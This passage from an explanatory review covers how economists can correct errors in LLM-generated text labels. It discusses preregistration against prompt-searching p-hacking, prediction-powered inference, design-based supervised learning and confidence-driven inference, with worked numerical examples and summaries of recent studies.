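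*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) uses questions with known answers to avoid relying on an uncertain human standard. One task was to label 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020 as written by a person or by AI. The reviews predate public chatbots, so the correct share of AI reviews is zero. The other was to judge which of two consecutive days in a person's food diary had fewer calories. There was no intervention between the two days, and the second day had fewer calories about half the time.

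The study tested 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models released between August 2025 and May 2026. It counted a result as false if at least 3% of reviews were labeled AI, or if the second day was lower in at least 53% of pairs.

On the reviews, no combination reached 3% with any of the five newest models. The diaries were less reassuring, as 44 of 184 usable results reached 53%, including five of the seven from GPT-5.5. But with 100 pairs, chance alone can easily produce 53%. A conventional one-sided test would require 59%, and only two of the 184 results reached that. The same lean would matter more in a large dataset, since 53% of 10,000 pairs would be highly significant.

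The main purpose of the study by Thomas and colleagues was to test a remedy for deliberate hacking. Preregistration means publicly committing to an analysis before collecting the data, which achieves little when a researcher can already try every prompt on an existing model. They therefore propose that researchers preregister the prompt and settings, then run them on the first suitable model released afterwards. The median wait for such a model during their study would have been about ten days.

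Of the false results on one model, 74% disappeared on the next model in the review task and 73% in the diary task. The diary figure is about what would be expected if the two models' results were unrelated, since 76% of all diary results were below 53%. A researcher who searches for a favourable prompt therefore gains almost nothing from the search, which is the purpose of the protocol. But the remaining risk of a false result is about the same as for someone who never searched, and an error that most models share would carry over to the next model.

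### When model labels can replace human ones

Ludwig and colleagues examine when a researcher can put model labels straight into a regression. They compare the labels with those from a measurement procedure that the researcher trusts but may be unable to afford, such as having trained experts read every text. They prove that model labels are safe for every possible research question only if they match that procedure on every text. Even a few errors could distort a result if they all fell in one group.

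This condition is stricter than any one project needs. In a single regression with the label as the outcome, errors do no harm if they are unrelated to the explanatory variables. But the researcher can only find that out by comparing some of the labels with the trusted procedure. (Texts that the model saw in training are a separate problem, which matters most for forecasts.)

To show that label errors matter in practice, Ludwig and colleagues labelled financial headlines from 2019 as good, bad or neutral news, using five models with nine prompts each. They regressed the share returns of the company in each headline on the labels. The middle 90% of estimates for next-day returns ran from −2.48 to 0.08 for good news and from 0.09 to 3.47 for bad news.

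The estimates quoted here appear to show that good news lowered share prices and bad news raised them, probably because the regression also included an interaction between the label and each model's own rating of how big the news was. The estimates therefore describe news of size zero, which is hard to interpret. They are good evidence that the choice of model and prompt changes a coefficient, but we can learn little from them about how markets react to headlines.

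In their second example, several models labelled the topics of 10,000 bills in the US Congress, and the researchers tested whether a topic was more common among certain bills, for example those sponsored by Democrats. Depending on the model and prompt, the share of health bills was between 0.3 and 1.6 percentage points higher among bills sponsored by Democrats. The direction of the relationships was mostly stable. The middle 90% of estimates clearly included both positive and negative values for only one of the 15 relationships reported. For a fairly concrete label such as a bill's topic, the choice of model seems to affect the size of a result more than its sign.

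An economist studying how managers talk about debt wants an answer that does not depend on which model is available. If researchers instead defined the concept as whatever a particular model returns, the labels would be correct by definition, but Ludwig and colleagues ask whether researchers would have to revisit all work based on GPT-5 once GPT-6 appeared. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, a review of AI measurement for economists, add that results would no longer be comparable across studies, even studies of the same question.

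### Prediction-powered inference

The alternative is to have people label a random sample of the texts, use it to measure the model's average error, and remove that error from the result. Statisticians have corrected cheap measurements this way for decades. The version for machine-learning models has become known as prediction-powered inference. For a simple average, it is

estimate = average model label (all texts) + average of (human label − model label) (human-labelled texts)

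Suppose the model labels 31% of 10,000 passages negative. People also label a random 500 of them, and the human share of negatives is 4 percentage points lower than the model's share on the same 500. Subtracting those 4 points from 31% gives a corrected estimate of 27%.

The correction works even if the model is bad, because it measures the errors instead of making assumptions about them. But it is only as precise as that measurement. Ignoring a small overlap between the two samples, the standard error is

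√[variance of model labels / 10,000 + variance of (human − model) / 500]

If people and the model disagree on 20% of passages, the second variance is 0.20 − 0.04², or about 0.198, and the standard error is 2.0 percentage points. The 500 human labels alone would also give 27% with a standard error of 2.0 points, so adding the 10,000 model labels doesn't make the estimate more precise. If people and the model disagree on only 8% of passages, the standard error falls to 1.3 points.

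A refinement gives the model labels less weight when they are poor.

estimate = human average + w × (model average over all texts − model average over human-labelled texts)

With w = 1 this is the formula above, and with w = 0 it ignores the model. The best weight depends on how strongly the two sets of labels correlate. Dell and Rambachan give a formula for how many human labels the combined data are worth. With n human labels, N texts and a correlation of ρ,

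effective sample size = n × N / [n + (N − n)(1 − ρ²)]

In the example, if the model's share is 4 points too high in both cases, ρ is about 0.52 with 20% disagreement and 0.81 with 8%. The 500 human labels are then worth about 670 and 1,330 labels, respectively. The standard errors are 1.7 and 1.2 points, so even the poorer model helps a little if it is weighted correctly. With a perfect model, the 500 labels would be worth 10,000.

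### Design-based supervised learning

Many researchers want to run a regression rather than estimate an average, and some sample texts with unequal probabilities. Design-based supervised learning (DSL) handles both cases by calculating a corrected label for each text.

corrected label = model label + (R / π) × (human label − model label)

R is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 if not, and π is the probability that the researcher selected it for human labelling. Most texts keep the model's label. For texts that a person labelled, the formula scales up the model's error, because each of these texts also represents similar texts that nobody labelled.

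In the earlier example of an enriched sample, the model labelled 300 of 2,500 passages "negative". A coder read 100 of those, or one in three, and found 20 false labels, then read 200 of the rest, or one in eleven, and found six missed cases. A false label therefore gets a corrected value of 1 + 3 × (0 − 1), or −2, and a missed case gets 0 + 11 × (1 − 0), or 11. Neither value makes sense as a label for one passage, but the sum over all passages is 300 − 60 + 66, or 306, which gives a corrected share of negative passages of 12.2%.

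The economist can then use these corrected values as the outcome in an ordinary regression. If the label is an explanatory variable, substituting the corrected values for it doesn't work, because their large random variation would itself bias the slope. The economist must instead apply the correction to the equations that define the regression. Dell and Rambachan point to free software that handles labels used as outcomes or as explanatory variables.

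Each passage's probability of being selected for human coding must be known and greater than zero. If coders read only passages that contain the word "debt", the sample has no information about the model's errors on the other passages, and no formula can recover that information.

### Confidence-driven inference

Human labels are most useful where the language model is likely to be wrong. Confidence-driven inference (CDI) prompts the language model for a confidence rating on each label, then trains a small statistical model to predict errors from those ratings. Passages with higher predicted error are more likely to go to a human coder. The final estimate accounts for those unequal chances, as DSL does, and includes a weight that sets how much the language model's labels count.

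Models' statements about their own confidence are often unreliable. In CDI, bad confidence scores make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, because the researcher still knows each passage's chance of selection.

If a passage with a 1% chance of selection is mislabeled, its error counts 100 times, so a single confident mistake could change the whole result. The version in the LLM hacking study therefore drew part of the sample uniformly, to give every passage a reasonable chance of selection.

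### Fewer false effects, more missed ones

All these corrections increase the estimated uncertainty compared with using model labels alone, so fewer results are statistically significant. The invented example below again compares airlines and retailers, with 5,000 passages from each industry and human labels for 250 of them. The model's recall is 80% in both industries, and its false-positive rate is 10% for airlines and 5% for retailers. The middle column shows the results when the true share is 20% in both industries, and the last column shows them when it is 25% for airlines and 20% for retailers.

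| Labels used | Chance of finding a gap that doesn't exist | Chance of finding a real 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Model only | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Human only | 5% | 27% |
| Model, corrected with human labels (w = 1) | 5% | 40% |

Using model labels alone, the economist would nearly always detect the real gap, but would also detect a gap if none existed, and would estimate the real one at 7.5 points. Correction removes the false finding but misses the real gap more often than not. It is still better than using only the human labels. More model labels would hardly help, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 500 passages that people read. To detect the gap reliably, the economist needs more human labels or a more accurate model.

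### The test of 21 remedies

The LLM hacking study compared 21 remedies that use between 25 and 1,000 human labels. The remedies differed in how texts were chosen for human labelling (at random, by low model confidence or with CDI's method), how the labels were used (alone, mixed with model labels or in a correction) and which of three methods was used to choose the model. Remedies that used only human labels needed no model, so there were 21 combinations instead of 27.

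Replacing some model labels with human ones still left false effects in 30% to 38% of cases, because most labels still came from the model. CDI brought the rate down to about the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels, and DSL also reduced it a great deal. But missed effects rose by up to 60 percentage points compared with simply mixing human and model labels.

Surprisingly, using 1,000 human labels and no model worked best overall, with a risk of about 20%. The paper recommends collecting as many expert labels as possible and using corrections cautiously.

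This finding may not generalise far. The study included datasets in which human labels covered up to 70% of the texts, and it judged each result against human labels for the whole dataset. With 1,000 labels for 1,500 texts, human labels alone are bound to come close to that standard, because they make up two-thirds of it. An economist with 1,000 labels for a million passages doesn't have this advantage. The models were also weaker than today's, and a weak model can add little, as the example with 20% disagreement shows.

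Ludwig and colleagues got a more favourable result with the congressional bills. They repeatedly drew samples of 5,000 bills, used trained coders' topic labels for 250 of them, and compared the results with those from using the coders' labels for all 10,000 bills. The table shows how often a nominal 95% confidence interval contained the right answer, across many topics, sponsor characteristics and prompts.

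| Model | Uncorrected, typical case | Uncorrected, bad case | Corrected, typical case | Corrected, bad case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 64% | 93% | 90% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91% | 59% | 93% | 90% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78% | 39% | 93% | 91% |

The typical case is the median, and the bad case is the fifth percentile. Regressions using GPT-4o's uncorrected labels were usually fine, but a researcher without human labels could not have known which ones were not. The corrected intervals were always slightly too narrow but never badly wrong. Results were similar with only 125 human labels.

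In every combination, the corrected estimates were also closer to the truth, on average, than estimates from the 250 human labels alone. This conflicts with the hacking study less than it seems to. An estimate can be closer to the truth and still miss the 5% threshold. People had also labelled only one bill in 20 here, and a bill's topic is easier to label than, say, a tweet's ideology.

Their correction for a regression is simple. The economist regresses the model labels on the explanatory variables, regresses the model's errors on the same variables in the human-labelled sample, and subtracts the second set of slopes from the first. (The paper's displayed formula has a plus sign, but its own derivation and instructions require subtraction.)

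### What correction leaves unsolved

Every correction moves the result towards what the human coders would have found, so it reproduces their mistakes. If coders saw the model's labels first and mostly accepted them, the measured error would be close to zero. The correction would then leave the bias in place and produce a small standard error.

The passages used to measure the errors must also be separate from those used to choose the prompt, as in any final test.

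Researchers disagree about whether correction prevents deliberate hacking. Ludwig and colleagues argue that it greatly reduces the problem, because corrected estimates from any model or prompt all estimate the same quantity. Thomas and colleagues object that a researcher can still try many versions and report the best. Both points are right, but correction leaves much less scope for this, because all the versions share one set of human labels and so their results cannot differ as much as uncorrected ones. Preregistering the prompt and the model would remove most of the scope that remains.

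Label errors are also difficult to correct in an index, because the economist averages many passages into one debt score per company and quarter, while people label single passages. Dell and Rambachan recommend correcting the average first. The remaining error is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks a regression slope, but standard methods can estimate and undo this shrinkage. Their example is a yearly index of uncertainty about economic policy, built from news articles. An index for each company is harder to correct, since 500 human labels spread over 400 companies provide only about one label per company.

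### When there is no random human sample

Dell and Rambachan liken a random human-labelled sample to a randomised experiment because it is the method that needs the fewest assumptions. They suggest that a couple of hundred careful labels are often enough for a yes-or-no category if the model is reasonably accurate, and that the quality of the labels matters more than the quantity. They mainly advise using the model to extend a measurement the researcher can already defend on a small scale. Rambachan co-wrote both papers, so their agreement on this point is not independent support.

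Sometimes the only human labels come from another period or place. For example, the economist might have gold labels for calls from 2015 to 2020 but want to study calls from 2026. Something must then stay the same between the two periods, and Dell and Rambachan describe two possibilities.

One assumption behind the correction is that the model's error rates stay the same from the old calls to the new ones. Suppose 30% of the passages in the old calls were truly negative, and the model labeled them with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%. If the model labels 17% of the new passages negative, the correction formula estimates their true negative share as (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 10%.

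The other assumption is that a label is as likely to be correct in the new calls as in the old ones. In the old calls, 77% of passages labelled negative were actually negative, and so were 9% of the rest. In the new calls, 17% of passages were labelled negative, so the estimated share of passages that are actually negative is 0.17 × 0.77 + 0.83 × 0.09, or about 20%.

The same data therefore support 10% or 20%, depending on the assumption. If managers talk about debt the same way as before but less often, constant error rates are more plausible, and 10% is the better answer. A new model version would undermine either assumption, because both depend on the old version's pattern of errors.

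Researchers who have no human labels can try to estimate error rates from how often several models agree. For a yes-or-no label, three models are enough in theory if each is better than chance and they make their mistakes independently. Independence usually fails because language models often make the same mistakes, and the method would treat a shared mistake as the correct label.

Dell and Rambachan describe a more cautious version that allows for a limited amount of shared error. It produces a range of possible results instead of one number, and it also gives the amount of shared error that would overturn the conclusion. The economist could then compare that amount with how often the models make the same mistakes on texts that people have labelled.
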